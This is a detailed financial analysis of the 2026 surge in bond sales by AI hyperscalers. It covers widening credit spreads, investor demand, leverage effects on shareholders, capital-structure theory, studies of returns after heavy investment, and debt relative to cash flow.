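Alphabet's large order book a month later was partly due to a market recovery. Treasuries had risen in price at the start of August, and investors had become more willing to buy technology bonds. But Alphabet also opened with unusually generous terms. A Bloomberg story in Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that the first spreads were as much as 40 basis points above those on Alphabet's existing debt. BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* put the concession on Alphabet's long bonds at more than 20 basis points, even after spreads tightened from the opening offer. Nvidia had paid a concession of five basis points in June. Alphabet's final 40-year spread was also higher than Amazon's in July, despite Alphabet's better credit rating. A full order book shows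 that investors liked the opening terms, but that may be because the spread was high.

Some sellers could not tighten their terms. In the last week of July, a firm linked to the fund manager BlackRock sold $12.5 billion of bonds for a Meta data center in Texas. Early demand was weak, and the bonds sold at the initial price talk, which Advisor Perspectives calls rare for a high-grade deal.

*The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026) cites figures from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, on demand for hyperscaler bonds as a group. Orders per dollar of these bonds fell from nearly five in February to below two in July, while the ratio for all investment-grade bonds fell by only about half a point. Slok's July figure is lower than Amazon's 2.5, probably because it counts only the orders that remained after the tightening.

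### How far spreads have risen

In August 2026, hyperscaler bonds due in 2035 yielded 5.7%, a spread of 1.05 percentage points over Treasuries, according to LSEG. A year earlier they yielded 4.75%, with a spread of 0.44 points. Of the 0.95-point rise in yield, 0.61 points came from the wider spread and 0.34 from higher Treasury yields.

For a small change in the spread, a bond's price changes by roughly

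$$\frac{\Delta P}{P} \approx -D \times \Delta s$$

Here *Δs* is the change in the spread and *D* is the bond's modified duration, which measures how sensitive its price is to its yield. For a ten-year bond with a 4.75% coupon and a price of $100, *D* is about 7.8, so a 0.61-point rise in the spread should cut the price by about 4.8%. The full price formula gives a slightly smaller loss, 4.6%, because *D* shrinks as the yield rises. The wider spread alone costs the holder almost a year's interest. The rise in Treasury yields brings the total loss to about 7.1%.

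Longer bonds lose more value when yields rise. Amazon's 40-year bond from November 2025 pays 5.55%, while the one it sold in July pays 6.25%. For the older bond to yield 6.25% as well, its price has to fall to about $90 per $100 of face value. Buyers who lose that much within a year have good reason to ask for a higher yield next time.

By September, AI-related bonds had an average spread of about 115 basis points in Goldman Sachs data, compared with 78 for the whole US investment-grade market. The gap between AI companies and other companies is a little larger, because the market average includes the AI companies' own bonds. The market average has hardly moved since. On November 30, Matt Brill, who runs North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, put it in the high 70s in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026).

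AI spreads probably rose above 115 basis points after September. The newsletter Daily Chartbook ran the headline *Credit spreads on hyperscalers and big chip companies have blown out* (2026) on November 12, and credit default swaps on several of the companies had reached records in October. The September gap of 37 basis points is therefore probably a low estimate for December.

A global measure of corporate bond spreads widened to 1.29 percentage points on October 23, the highest since May 2025, according to 정 (2026), in *AI 투자에 美 회사채 발행 역대 최대...올해 1.76조 달러*. Treasury yields had fallen by more than 0.2 percentage points from their recent peak, so companies' total borrowing costs rose less than the spread did, and some may have fallen.

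Borrowing costs also vary widely around the average among AI companies. Microsoft, which has triple-A ratings, paid 65 basis points for ten years at the end of October, less than both the market average and what Amazon paid in July. SpaceX, which has owned the AI developer xAI since before its June bond sale, is at the other extreme and pays up to 6.65% on the June bonds. In October, an Apollo-led financing of chips for SpaceX was expected to pay up to 8.75% on its riskiest piece, according to *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* (Ehsan, 2026). The June and October bonds aren't equivalent, because the October bonds depend on a five-year equipment lease and some of their buyers are repaid only after others.

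### Too many bonds from too few companies

KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*, a Reuters report from September 22, 2026, describes how investors in investment-grade bonds treated AI companies with caution and competed for almost everyone else's debt. The insurance broker Aon received $65 billion of orders for a $13.5 billion bond sale that month, 4.8 times the amount offered, and its banks cut the spread on the 30-year bond by 35 basis points. Loren Moran, a portfolio manager at Wellington Management, said that many buyers preferred to invest outside the AI boom.

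The portfolio managers in the report objected to the amount of borrowing and how hard it was to predict, but said they were not worried about defaults. Many funds also limit how much they can lend to a single company. According to Moran, some large investors are close to those limits once they add bonds from related data center ventures to the parent company's own debt.

A limit like this can stop a fund from buying more of a company's debt, however high the yield. Suppose a fund has $10 billion and may hold at most 2% of it, or $200 million, in the debt of one company. Off-balance-sheet deals count toward the same limit as ordinary bonds, so if the fund owns $150 million of Meta's bonds and $50 million of bonds from a data center venture that Meta supports, it can't buy more of either. Meta then has to find buyers who own less of its debt, and it may have to offer a higher spread to attract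 them.

John Lloyd of the fund manager Janus Henderson compared the selling around Amazon's deal to selling one house to buy another, but said these bonds are already plentiful and most portfolios have all they need. Lloyd considered the companies financially sound and did not think the fall in their bond prices meant their credit had weakened. Janus Henderson still held less technology debt than its benchmark because it expected more bonds to come, 金融界 reports.

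Bond prices can fall before new bonds are sold if investors expect the sales. An investor who thinks a company will sell more bonds in three months at a higher spread has little reason to accept today's. Buyers have good reason to think this way, because Goldman Sachs expects the hyperscalers to sell a record $420 billion of debt in 2027, 60% more than its estimate for 2026. In July, JPMorgan strategists similarly attributed the wider spreads to investors trying to price in accelerating sales.

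Unexpected bond sales make the problem worse. Bank of America called Amazon's July sale a "surprise", and it came only four months after the company sold $37 billion of bonds. Nick Elfner of Breckinridge Capital Advisors told Reuters that investors can plan for heavy borrowing if managers give clear guidance, but that unexpected sales damage confidence. The companies seem aware of this. Amazon let investors know that the July sale covered its dollar borrowing needs for 2026, though it kept the option of selling more if conditions were attractive. Alphabet said through its banks that it planned to borrow in the US market twice a year.

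### Doubts about repayment

Simple arithmetic supports the managers who say they aren't worried about default. If lenders lose 60% of their money when a company defaults, an extra spread of 0.61 points would fully compensate them for an extra default risk of about 1% a year, or nearly 10% over ten years. Hardly anyone thinks the default risk of Alphabet or Amazon has risen that much, so most of the increase in their spreads must compensate lenders for something else, most likely the supply of bonds.

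A company downgraded from AA to BBB will probably still repay its debt, but its existing bonds will lose value as its rating falls. *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*, an article in Chief Investment Officer, reports that John Queen, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, has seen bonds from hyperscaler-type companies rated AA and A trade as if they were rated BBB or even BB, the upper end of junk. Those prices could mean that investors expect downgrades, or only that they hold too many of the bonds.

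Supply alone does not seem to explain Meta's spreads. By Brill's count, Meta had sold $25 billion of dollar bonds in 2026, far less than Amazon's $63 billion or Alphabet's $45 billion, and those two had each sold roughly another $35 billion in foreign currencies. Yet Aviva Investors (2026) found in July that Meta's spreads had widened significantly compared with those of its peers, and that its longer bonds traded like those of many BBB companies despite its AA- rating. Aviva attributed this to Meta's heavy spending, its less diversified business and uncertainty about how it will make money from AI. Amazon and Alphabet rent computing power to other companies, while Meta still depends mostly on advertising.

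The test is imperfect because Meta's debt is considerably larger if investors count the Louisiana and Texas data centers. Even then, it would be less than Amazon's, so at least part of Meta's higher spread seems to reflect investors' doubt about its returns.

The terms of recent deals also suggest some doubt. Brill reports that lenders increasingly want faster repayment, stronger lease protections, more collateral, and finished projects instead of projects still under construction. A buyer who was only tired of so many bonds could ask for a higher yield, whereas collateral and lease protections are useful mainly if something goes wrong.

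In February 2026, 23% of investment-grade investors surveyed by Bank of America named an AI bubble as their biggest worry, up from 9% in December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *‘AI Bubble’ Becomes Credit’s Biggest Scare, BofA Survey Shows* (2026). It was the first time the subject had topped the list, though more than three quarters of respondents chose something else. Those who did name a bubble may have worried less about Alphabet missing a payment than about how a crash would affect weaker companies or the price of everything else in their portfolios.

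In July Slok wrote that investors might need wider spreads to absorb more hyperscaler bonds. By mid-September he had concluded that the market was reassessing "hyperscaler credit fundamentals", as the price of default insurance was rising for hyperscalers but steady for banks. Ally Betancourt of J.P. Morgan Private Bank thinks such concerns may be overblown, since much of the borrowing is by companies with low debt and growing earnings.

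Recent earnings support Betancourt. Brill calculates that the hyperscalers' debt rose by $365 billion after the end of 2024, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation rose by $323 billion. That is about $1.13 of new debt for each new dollar of yearly earnings, well under the three-to-one ratio that Goldman Sachs considers compatible with investment grade. The comparison leaves out depreciation, which matters because chips wear out or become obsolete quickly. It is also a poor guide to Oracle, whose credit is much weaker than the group's average.

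On balance, bond supply explains most of what Amazon and Alphabet pay, and doubts about returns explain a larger part of what Meta and Oracle pay. Colby Stilson of Brown Advisory cited both the coming supply and the difficulty of seeing what the investment will earn as reasons to be selective. The two also reinforce each other, because a company whose data centers earn less than expected will have to borrow for longer.

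### Why higher spreads have not slowed borrowing

Investors have kept buying the companies' new bonds. Total US investment-grade sales reached a record of about $1.76 trillion on October 26, and Microsoft added its $25 billion three days later. Even in Amazon's weak sale, investors ordered more bonds than the company offered. Bank of America wrote that investors were "pushing back", but judged the resistance not yet very significant.

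The extra interest is tiny for a company of Amazon's size. An additional 0.4 percentage points on all $25 billion of its July bonds would cost $100 million a year. That is about 0.05% of Amazon's projected capex for 2026, which was about $200 billion at the time of the sale. AllianceBernstein's head of investment-grade credit told Bloomberg that higher costs were not holding back borrowing, since much of the money for AI infrastructure comes from technology companies that are less sensitive to interest rates.

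TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* makes a similar argument based on returns. Hyperscalers have earned an average of 17.75% on their invested capital over 20 years, and they can borrow at 5.5% to 7%, so spreads widening by about 30 basis points barely changes the case for borrowing. But the 17.75% comes largely from search, advertising, software and online retail, and new data centers may earn much less. The firm also calls 30- to 50-year debt a natural match for data centers because data centers have long economic lives. That is reasonable for the land and the building, but much of the money goes on chips that will need replacing several times before such a bond matures.

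Borrowers who don't react to the price of credit create a problem for lenders. In most markets, a higher price reduces borrowing, which helps to steady the price. Queen asked whether hyperscalers that expect returns of 30% or more really care about 50 or 100 basis points. If they don't, today's bonds may be good value and next year's even better, so an investor can gain by waiting.

Lon Erickson of Thornburg Investment Management told Reuters that many investors prefer to keep money available in case spreads widen further. Brill is also holding back cash at Invesco, and expects AI bonds to become cheaper as more companies compete for capital. This caution widens spreads now, but it should also limit how far they widen, because the same investors plan to buy once the bonds are cheap enough. Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to reach a low of about minus $200 billion in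 2027 and turn positive again by 2029, with borrowing needs possibly starting to decline in 2028.

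## What the debt does to shareholders' profits and risk

Amazon and its rivals keep borrowing at higher spreads because the extra interest is small next to their income. Shareholders bear that interest and also take on more risk, because each company owes the same amount whether or not its new data centers make money. For most of these companies, the risk matters far more than the interest.

### The interest bill

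The $309 billion in Bank of America's count costs about $17.6 billion a year in interest at 5.7%, the yield on hyperscaler bonds in August. That is 2.4% of the five hyperscalers' operating cash flow, which was running at about $724 billion a year in the first nine months of 2026, based on Ehsan's figures.

Even 2.4% is too high, because the count includes other borrowers. If a quarter of the hyperscalers' bonds were in foreign currencies, their part of the $309 billion was probably $176–209 billion. That costs them $10–12 billion a year, or about 1.5% of their operating cash flow. At their actual coupons, the fixed-rate bonds Amazon sold in July cost it $1.3 billion a year, less than 1% of its operating cash flow.

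Interest rates on new bonds rose in the autumn. Moltzen (2026), in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*, gives the rates on three bonds due in 2046: 6.15% for Microsoft, 7.35% for Meta and 8.65% for Oracle. Twenty-year bonds usually pay more than ten-year ones, so these rates are not quite comparable with the 5.7%. But even at Oracle's rate, annual interest on the whole $309 billion would have been $26.7 billion, less than 4% of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow.

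Moltzen also warns that several of the companies have old bonds coming due in 2027, with interest rates between 0.8% and 4.55%. Those bonds total only about $15 billion. In the worst case, if all of them carried a 0.8% rate and were refinanced at 8.65%, the companies would pay an extra $1.2 billion a year in interest.

Interest could become a real burden if heavy borrowing continued for years. Goldman Sachs estimated that the hyperscalers could borrow about $2 trillion more and remain investment grade. At 5.7%, interest on that additional debt would cost $114 billion a year, or 16% of their current operating cash flow.

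### Why a bad investment costs more than the interest

If the borrowers spent the entire $309 billion on chips that last five years, the chips would lose about $62 billion of value a year, three and a half times the annual interest. If half of the investment proved worthless, the loss would be about $155 billion, or almost nine years of interest. So the debt can seriously harm shareholders only if the investments it pays for do worse than expected.

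Nobody knows how long the chips will stay useful. Sridharan (2026), in *Beware the Debt-Fuelled AI Boom*, puts their life at two to three years if they are used to train AI models, and up to seven if they only answer users' requests. Companies spread the cost of equipment over its assumed life through a yearly charge called depreciation. According to a Goldman Sachs analysis cited in the column, assuming a life of three years instead of five would raise the industry's total depreciation from $3 trillion to $4 trillion. In 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five and took a charge of $920 million.

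*Bank of America predicts an ‘air pocket,’ not an AI bubble* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports a much more alarming calculation by Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM. He said that $8 trillion of AI investment would require about $800 billion of profit a year just to pay the interest. This assumes that companies borrow all the money at 10%. If debt pays for a third of it, the share Goldman Sachs expects in 2026, and costs 5.7%, the interest is about $152 billion. The $800 billion makes more sense as the total return that lenders and shareholders might want on the money. Krishna's other objection, that companies will have to replace the equipment after five years, is stronger. On $8 trillion, that would mean $1.6 trillion of depreciation a year.

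### How debt magnifies gains and losses

Leverage means borrowing to own more assets than shareholders have paid for. Suppose a company has $100 of assets. In one version, shareholders supplied all the money. In the other, they supplied $70 and lenders supplied $30 at 5.7%, so the company owes $1.71 of interest a year. The table ignores taxes.

| Return on the assets | Shareholders' return without debt | Shareholders' return with $30 of debt |
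|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12% | 14.7% |
| 0% | 0% | −2.4% |
| −10% | −10% | −16.7% |

When the assets earn $12, the indebted company has $10.29 left after interest, which is 14.7% of $70. When they lose $10, it still owes the interest, so shareholders lose $11.71. The general formula is

$$r_E = r_A + \frac{D}{E}(r_A - r_D)$$

where *r<sub>E</sub>* is the return to shareholders, *r<sub>A</sub>* the return on the assets, *r<sub>D</sub>* the interest rate, *D* the debt and *E* the shareholders' money. Debt helps shareholders whenever the assets earn more than 5.7% and hurts them whenever the assets earn less. It also widens the range of outcomes. The gap between the best and worst rows is 22 percentage points without debt and about 31 with it.

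Most hyperscalers have far less debt, relative to the value of their shares, than the company in this example. At the end of October, Microsoft and Alphabet together had a market value of about $7.3 trillion. EconoTimes reports that the seven technology companies in the Federal Reserve's count owed more than $800 billion at midyear. If Microsoft and Alphabet alone had owed all $800 billion, debt would still have been about a tenth of their combined debt and share value. Debt at that level makes shareholders' gains and losses about 11% larger, compared with 43% in the example.

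But a fall in a company's share price raises its ratio of debt to market value even without new borrowing. The companies' leases and guarantees also magnify losses much as debt does, because the rent is due in bad years too. Lichtenberg reports that these commitments have grown faster than the companies' debt.

### When borrowing should make no difference

It might seem that shareholders are better off with debt in good years and worse off in bad ones, and that the overall effect depends on which are more common. In *The Cost of Capital, Corporation Finance and the Theory of Investment* (1958), the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed that under certain conditions borrowing leaves the total value of a company unchanged:

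$$V_L = V_U$$

Here *V<sub>L</sub>* is the value of a company with debt, counting its shares and its bonds, and *V<sub>U</sub>* is the value of an identical company without debt.

Their proof relies on investors being able to borrow for themselves. Someone who buys a tenth of the indebted company's shares pays $7 and, if the assets earn 12%, receives $1.03 of the profit. Someone else could buy a tenth of the debt-free company for $10, using $7 of savings and $3 borrowed at 5.7%. That investor would receive $1.20 of profit, pay 17 cents of interest and also keep $1.03. The two investments produce the same result whatever the assets earn. If the indebted company sold for more than the debt-free one, investors could sell its shares and get the same return for less by borrowing to buy shares in the debt-free company, until the prices matched.

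Shareholders expect a higher average return from the indebted company only as compensation for the extra risk. If investors require 10% on the debt-free company, the formula above gives 11.8% for the indebted company's shares. The higher required return offsets the higher expected profit.

Modigliani and Miller assumed that there are no taxes, that default costs nothing beyond the money lost, that investors can borrow as cheaply as companies, that trading is free, and that managers and investors know the same things. They also assumed that the company makes the same investments however it raises the money.

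Taxes break the result in favor of debt, as the two economists set out in a 1963 correction to their paper. US companies can deduct interest from taxable profit but can't deduct dividends. At the federal rate of 21%, interest of $17.6 billion saves about $3.7 billion of tax a year and costs shareholders only $13.9 billion. If a company keeps the same debt forever, its value rises by

$$V_L = V_U + \tau D$$

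where *τ* is the tax rate. For $309 billion of debt, the gain is about $65 billion. That is an upper limit, since it requires the companies to keep the debt permanently and always have enough profit to use the deduction.

The risk of default can hurt shareholders long before a company fails. Customers and suppliers may leave, and managers may turn down good projects because most of the benefit would go to lenders. These problems are unlikely at a company rated AA and much more likely at one rated BBB-.

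The last assumption, that financing doesn't change what a company invests in, fits AI worst. Without bonds, the hyperscalers would have to build less or sell more shares. The debt helps shareholders if the extra data centers are worth their cost, but if it lets managers build too much, it harms shareholders even at a low interest rate.

### Bonds or new shares

A company that avoids debt by selling shares spreads both gains and losses over more owners. Suppose the owners of a business worth $70 need $30 for a data center. They can sell new shares and keep 70% of the enlarged company, or they can borrow at 5.7% and keep all of it. A year later, they own the following:

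| Value of the company after a year | Original owners' part after selling shares | Original owners' part after borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| $160 | $112 | $128.29 |
| $105.70 | $73.99 | $73.99 |
| $80 | $56 | $48.29 |

The original owners' drop from 100% to 70% is called dilution. If the company sells the new shares at a fair price, the original owners lose nothing on the day of the sale, because the company receives cash of equal value. They give up part of any later gains, but if the AI investments fail, the new shareholders bear part of the loss.

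Alphabet has used both methods and a hybrid of the two. Its quarterly filing, Alphabet (2026), lists two series of 6.25% mandatory convertible preferred stock. Holders receive a fixed dividend for a while and must then exchange the stock for ordinary shares. Existing ordinary shareholders therefore pay something like interest at first and are diluted later.

So far the dilution is slight. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter, about 0.4% of its market value.

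### Cash flow, buybacks and interest in 2026

Ehsan's figures imply that the hyperscalers' operating cash flow grew by about 29% in the first nine months of 2026, while their capex doubled. Shareholders received 9.3% of operating cash flow as dividends and buybacks, down from 27.4% a year earlier and the smallest share in at least 15 years. The companies cut only buybacks, while dividends rose from $33.9 billion to $37 billion.

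The 83% fall in buybacks directly lowers earnings per share by less than 1%, because the missing $68 billion would have bought less than 1% of Microsoft and Alphabet, and an even smaller part of all five companies. Shareholders also own the chips and buildings that the money bought instead, though the future value of these assets is uncertain.

Alphabet's cash flow has fallen well behind its profit. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that free cash flow over twelve months fell 73% to $19.7 billion, and that the third quarter was the second negative one in a row. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds in that quarter, which would cost $1.6 billion a year in interest at 5.7%. Its depreciation rose 49% to $8.4 billion for the quarter, an increase of $11 billion at a yearly rate. The added depreciation on buildings and chips is already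 reducing profit growth by almost seven times as much as interest on the new bonds would.

The $182 billion of bonds the hyperscalers sold in the US market by the end of October adds about $10 billion a year to their combined interest at 5.7%. Their 2026 accounts will show less because a bond sold in October costs only two months of interest this year, and because US accounting rules require companies to add the interest on money tied up in construction to the cost of the building. That interest then lowers profit gradually as part of depreciation.

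These delays matter because shareholders focus on earnings. Mark Schilsky, a technology specialist at JPMorgan, told clients that investors care "so much more about EPS than FCF" (earnings per share than free cash flow), Ehsan reports. Most of this year's capex has yet to reduce earnings. If the new data centers fill with paying customers, revenue will cover the depreciation. Otherwise, earnings that looked healthy in 2026 could fall for several years while the company still has interest to pay. S&P doesn't expect free operating cash flow to recover until about 2029, according to 王.

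### What followed earlier borrowing and building

Economists have studied how shares performed after companies borrowed or invested heavily. The results are mostly bad for shareholders, but some apply to the hyperscalers better than others.

The most direct evidence on borrowing is Spiess and Affleck-Graves (1999), *The Long-Run Performance of Stock Returns Following Debt Offerings*. They followed the shares of US companies for five years after 392 sales of ordinary bonds and 400 sales of convertibles between 1975 and 1989, and compared them with companies of similar size and book value relative to market value. After sales of ordinary bonds, the shares lagged by an average of about 14 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, although the median shortfall was. After sales of convertibles, the gap was 37 points, which was statistically significant. Spiess and Affleck-Graves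 concluded that companies tend to sell debt, as they do shares, when their shares are overpriced.

The shortfall was larger for smaller, younger and Nasdaq-listed companies. Four of the five hyperscalers are listed on Nasdaq today, but in the 1970s and 1980s Nasdaq was mainly a market for small, young companies. In *Stock Market Liquidity and the Long-Run Stock Performance of Debt Issuers*, Butler and Wan (2010) found that the underperformance disappeared once they accounted for how easily the shares trade. Bond issuers' shares are easier to trade than those of the companies in the comparison group, and investors accept lower returns on such shares.

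The evidence on investment is stronger. Titman, Wei and Xie (2004), in *Capital Investments and Stock Returns*, compared each US company's capex as a share of sales with the company's average over the previous three years. They found that between 1973 and 1996, shares in the fifth of companies with the largest increases later returned about 2 percentage points a year less than shares in the fifth with the smallest, after adjusting for size, valuation and recent performance.

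Alphabet would almost certainly belong to the group with the largest increases. Rijo calculates that its capex was 40.3% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 23.4% a year earlier. Two percentage points a year on Alphabet's market value of about $3.5 trillion is roughly $70 billion, far more than the interest on its bonds.

Titman and colleagues also found that the effect was stronger in companies with high cash flow and little debt, whose managers had the most freedom to spend. It was absent in the years when hostile takeovers were common and managers who overspent could lose their jobs. They concluded that some managers expand their companies at shareholders' expense and that investors are slow to notice. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all entered the boom with plenty of cash and little debt, and nobody can take over Meta without Mark Zuckerberg's consent.

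This finding could mean that debt protects shareholders. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that interest payments force managers to hand over cash they might otherwise waste. Debt has this effect when a company borrows to pay its shareholders, as in a leveraged buyout. The hyperscalers are cutting payouts and borrowing to build more, so for now their debt gives managers more money to spend.

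*Asset Growth and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (Cooper, Gulen and Schill, 2008) uses a broader measure, the yearly growth in a company's total assets. It sorts US nonfinancial companies into ten groups by that growth and tracks their returns from 1968 to 2003. The slowest-growing tenth returned about 20 percentage points a year more than the fastest-growing tenth when every company counted equally, and about 13 points more when larger companies counted for more.

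Alphabet's total assets grew from $595.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $1,003.3 billion nine months later. That 69% growth would put it in or near the fastest-growing tenth of companies in most years. But its capex over those months was $132 billion, only about a third of the increase. Much of the rest probably reflects higher values for its stakes in other companies, and the theory of wasteful managers doesn't apply to those gains.

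Later studies found these effects to be weaker than first reported. Cooper and colleagues reported that the asset growth effect also held for large companies, but Fama and French (2008), in *Dissecting Anomalies*, found it only among small and very small ones. Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020), in *Replicating Anomalies*, retested 452 published patterns, giving less weight to tiny companies, and most failed. Asset growth survived, but its effect was much smaller than in the original paper. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, found that returns from trading on 97 such patterns were 58% lower after publication.

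The effects of borrowing and investment also overlap. *The New Issues Puzzle* (Lyandres, Sun and Zhang, 2008) found that companies that raise money invest more than others, and that adjusting for this removes about half of the underperformance after convertible bond sales. Adding up the numbers from these papers would therefore count some of the harm twice.

The pattern could also arise without managers wasting money. When investors are content with a low return, more projects look worthwhile, so companies invest more. The low returns that follow are then what investors agreed to. The data don't show how much of the effect comes from this and how much from bad projects.

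The research justifies only some suspicion about the hyperscalers. Its clearest results come from far smaller companies, and five companies could easily do better than an average over thousands. The finding on capex is the most relevant because it was strongest in cash-rich companies with little debt. Nothing in this research supports the idea that an investment-grade bond sale, by itself, is bad for shareholders.

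### The case that the debt is affordable

Defenders of the borrowing can point to large and growing profits. The cloud businesses, which rent out much of the new computing power, had an exceptional third quarter. The sources are Amazon, 王 and Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

| Business | Revenue, July–September 2026 | Growth over a year | Operating income | A year earlier |
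|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | $46.0 billion | 39% | $17.8 billion | $11.4 billion |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% | — | — |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | $11.1 billion | $3.6 billion |

Amazon's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, reached a record 13.9%. Alphabet's operating profit rose 30% to $40.6 billion. Its net income fell 24%, mainly because of losses on its stakes in other companies. Meta's operating profit fell 37% after $9.9 billion of legal costs, and would have risen about 11% without them.

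A rough calculation suggests that the new investment is earning well above the interest rate. Google Cloud's annualized operating income grew by about $30 billion, and Alphabet spent $160 billion on capex in the four quarters to September, which gives a return of about 19% before tax. The same calculation for Amazon gives about 12%, with $26 billion of extra operating income on $211 billion of net spending. Both numbers are crude because some of the spending went to other businesses and part of Google Cloud's growth came from selling chips. Much of the newest equipment is also not running yet, so it hasn't earned anything or begun to depreciate.

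Customers have also committed to buying more. Microsoft has $677 billion of contracted future commercial revenue, 73% more than a year earlier. 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, reports from Amazon's investor call that Amazon Web Services has a backlog of $578 billion. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said on the call that the company could afford the program and that it would permanently increase Amazon's revenue and free cash flow. He expects the cloud business to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

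However, a contract only brings in money if the customer can pay. Amazon has new cloud agreements with OpenAI, Meta, Oracle and Nvidia, among others. If investors stopped funding the AI boom, some of the customers behind the backlog would be in trouble at the same time as the companies counting on their payments.

Bank of America Institute's *Can the AI buildout keep building?* (2026), published a week after the $309 billion figure, compares the hyperscalers' return on invested capital with the interest rate on debt and the weighted average cost of capital. Return on invested capital is yearly operating profit as a share of all the money that lenders and shareholders have put in. The weighted average cost of capital combines the returns that lenders and shareholders each require. The hyperscalers' return was higher than both rates. If that continues, the paper argues, borrowing creates value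 for shareholders even after paying them for the risk.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Its data end in 2025, before most of the borrowing in question, and it averages returns on old and new investments together. Suppose a company has $500 billion invested in search and advertising at a return of 25%, and adds $500 billion of data centers that return 8%. Its average return falls to 16.5%, still well above a 10% cost of capital, even though the data centers earn less than investors require. The average would fall below the cost of capital only after the low-return investments had become very large.

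The Institute is more cautious than its chart suggests. It accepts that a boom becomes vulnerable when investment outpaces the cash flow needed to support it. It estimates that the hyperscalers could raise their yearly capex by another $250–370 billion based on earnings, but by only about $85 billion based on what the whole economy can supply.

### Is debt still falling relative to cash flow?

In December 2025, Bank of America's analysts found that the hyperscalers' debt was falling relative to their operating cash flow. They expected debt to grow from $356 billion in 2023 to $433 billion in 2025, and operating cash flow to grow from $378 billion to $577 billion. The ratio of debt to cash flow would fall from 0.94 to 0.75, as Ma (2025) reported in *AI hyperscalers have room for ‘elevated debt issuance’*. That same month, *Capital Market Outlook* (2025), from the bank's wealth management arm,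 Merrill, called the extra AI debt "no big deal".

That finding is probably no longer true. Operating cash flow for the twelve months to September 2026 was roughly $700 billion, counting an estimated $155 billion for the last quarter of 2025. For the ratio to stay at or below 0.75, debt could have risen by at most about $90 billion, to about $525 billion. The hyperscalers sold twice that increase in bonds in the US market alone by the end of October. To keep the ratio from rising, they would have had to repay about $90 billion of old debt in ten months, but the bonds Moltzen lists for all of 2027 total only $15 billion.

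Adding the US bond sales to the bank's starting figure gives debt of $615 billion and a ratio of 0.88. An allowance for bonds in foreign currencies raises the ratio to 0.97. Repayments would lower both ratios somewhat, so a ratio of around 0.9 seems likely, close to its 2023 level.

One count seems to contradict this. Leung (2026), in *No, Big Tech Isn’t Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt*, went through the five companies' filings in July and found about $430 billion of debt, almost exactly what Bank of America had forecast for the end of 2025. But the hyperscalers had already sold $110 billion of bonds by about March, so the total would almost certainly have risen if both figures measured debt the same way. The bank's figure probably includes leases or other items that Leung leaves out. Leung's count also comes too early to include Amazon's July sale or the large sales that followed.

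Cash flow is growing faster than the bank's analysts predicted, but so is spending. They forecast capex of $632 billion in 2029, and four of the companies already plan $720–740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald. Merrill showed a consensus forecast of positive free cash flow after dividends through 2027, but the five companies were $51 billion short after dividends in the first nine months of 2026. Savita Subramanian, the bank's head of US equity strategy, came closer. She warned in late 2025 that "capex funded by operating cash flow is running out", Rogelberg reports.

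A ratio of 0.9 is still low, because it means the companies owe less than one year of operating cash flow. According to 樊's account of the Fed's November report, strong cash flow limited their need to borrow at least until this year. If demand for AI collapsed, they could cut new spending and use the cash to repay debt, although their signed leases and contracts would slow them down. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft can afford their debt today and probably still could after a serious disappointment, when shareholders' losses would come mostly from the failed investments.

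According to the December analysis, Oracle was the one hyperscaler with little room to borrow, and its free cash flow was expected to stay negative until 2029. Moltzen puts its recent capex at $28.5 billion and its operating cash flow at $23.1 billion. Oracle has to raise the difference at rates of up to 8.65%, so its data centers must earn a much higher return than Microsoft's before shareholders profit.

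## How higher bond yields lower the value of shares

A company's shares can fall because other companies have borrowed, even if it has no debt itself. Investors compare the return they expect from a share with what they could earn elsewhere, so when bonds pay more, they will hold the same share only at a lower price. This can happen even if every hyperscaler pays its interest easily. How much AI borrowing hurts shareholders in this way depends on how far yields have risen and how much of the rise it caused.

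### A 7% bond against a 10% share

In August 2026, Mohit Mittal, who oversees core strategies at the bond manager PIMCO, said an investor getting 7% on bonds would need "at least 10% plus" from shares to find them more attractive. Dow Jones also quotes Mittal's view that a lot has to go right for hyperscaler shares to return more than 7% a year for ten years, while a lot has to go wrong for lenders to do badly.

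The extra three points compensate shareholders for being paid last. Over ten years, $100 grows to $197 at 7% and to $259 at 10%. If it paid no dividends, Alphabet, worth about $3.5 trillion, would have to be worth roughly $6.9 trillion in ten years to match the bond and $9.1 trillion to meet Mittal's standard.

Dow Jones doesn't identify the 7% bonds. They can't be typical hyperscaler bonds, since those due in 2035 yielded 5.7% that month. Very long debt from Meta is the closest match. In *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, a podcast from the same month, Patterson and Mallaby mention a Meta bond due in 2066 that yielded over 7%. The bonds could also be data center debt. According to Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), lenders to Meta's Hyperion venture got 6.58% in October 2025, at least a percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid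 on its own bonds. Treasury yields rose over the following year, so similar debt may well have paid 7% by August.

Mittal could also have meant a mixture of bonds. AdvisorAnalyst's *PIMCO's 2026 Secular Outlook* reports that in June PIMCO thought a global manager could build a portfolio yielding 5% to 7% without necessarily giving up quality. Whichever Mittal meant, 7% is near the top of what investment-grade lenders could get. At the 5.7% average yield, with the same three-point gap, shares would need an expected return of 8.7%.

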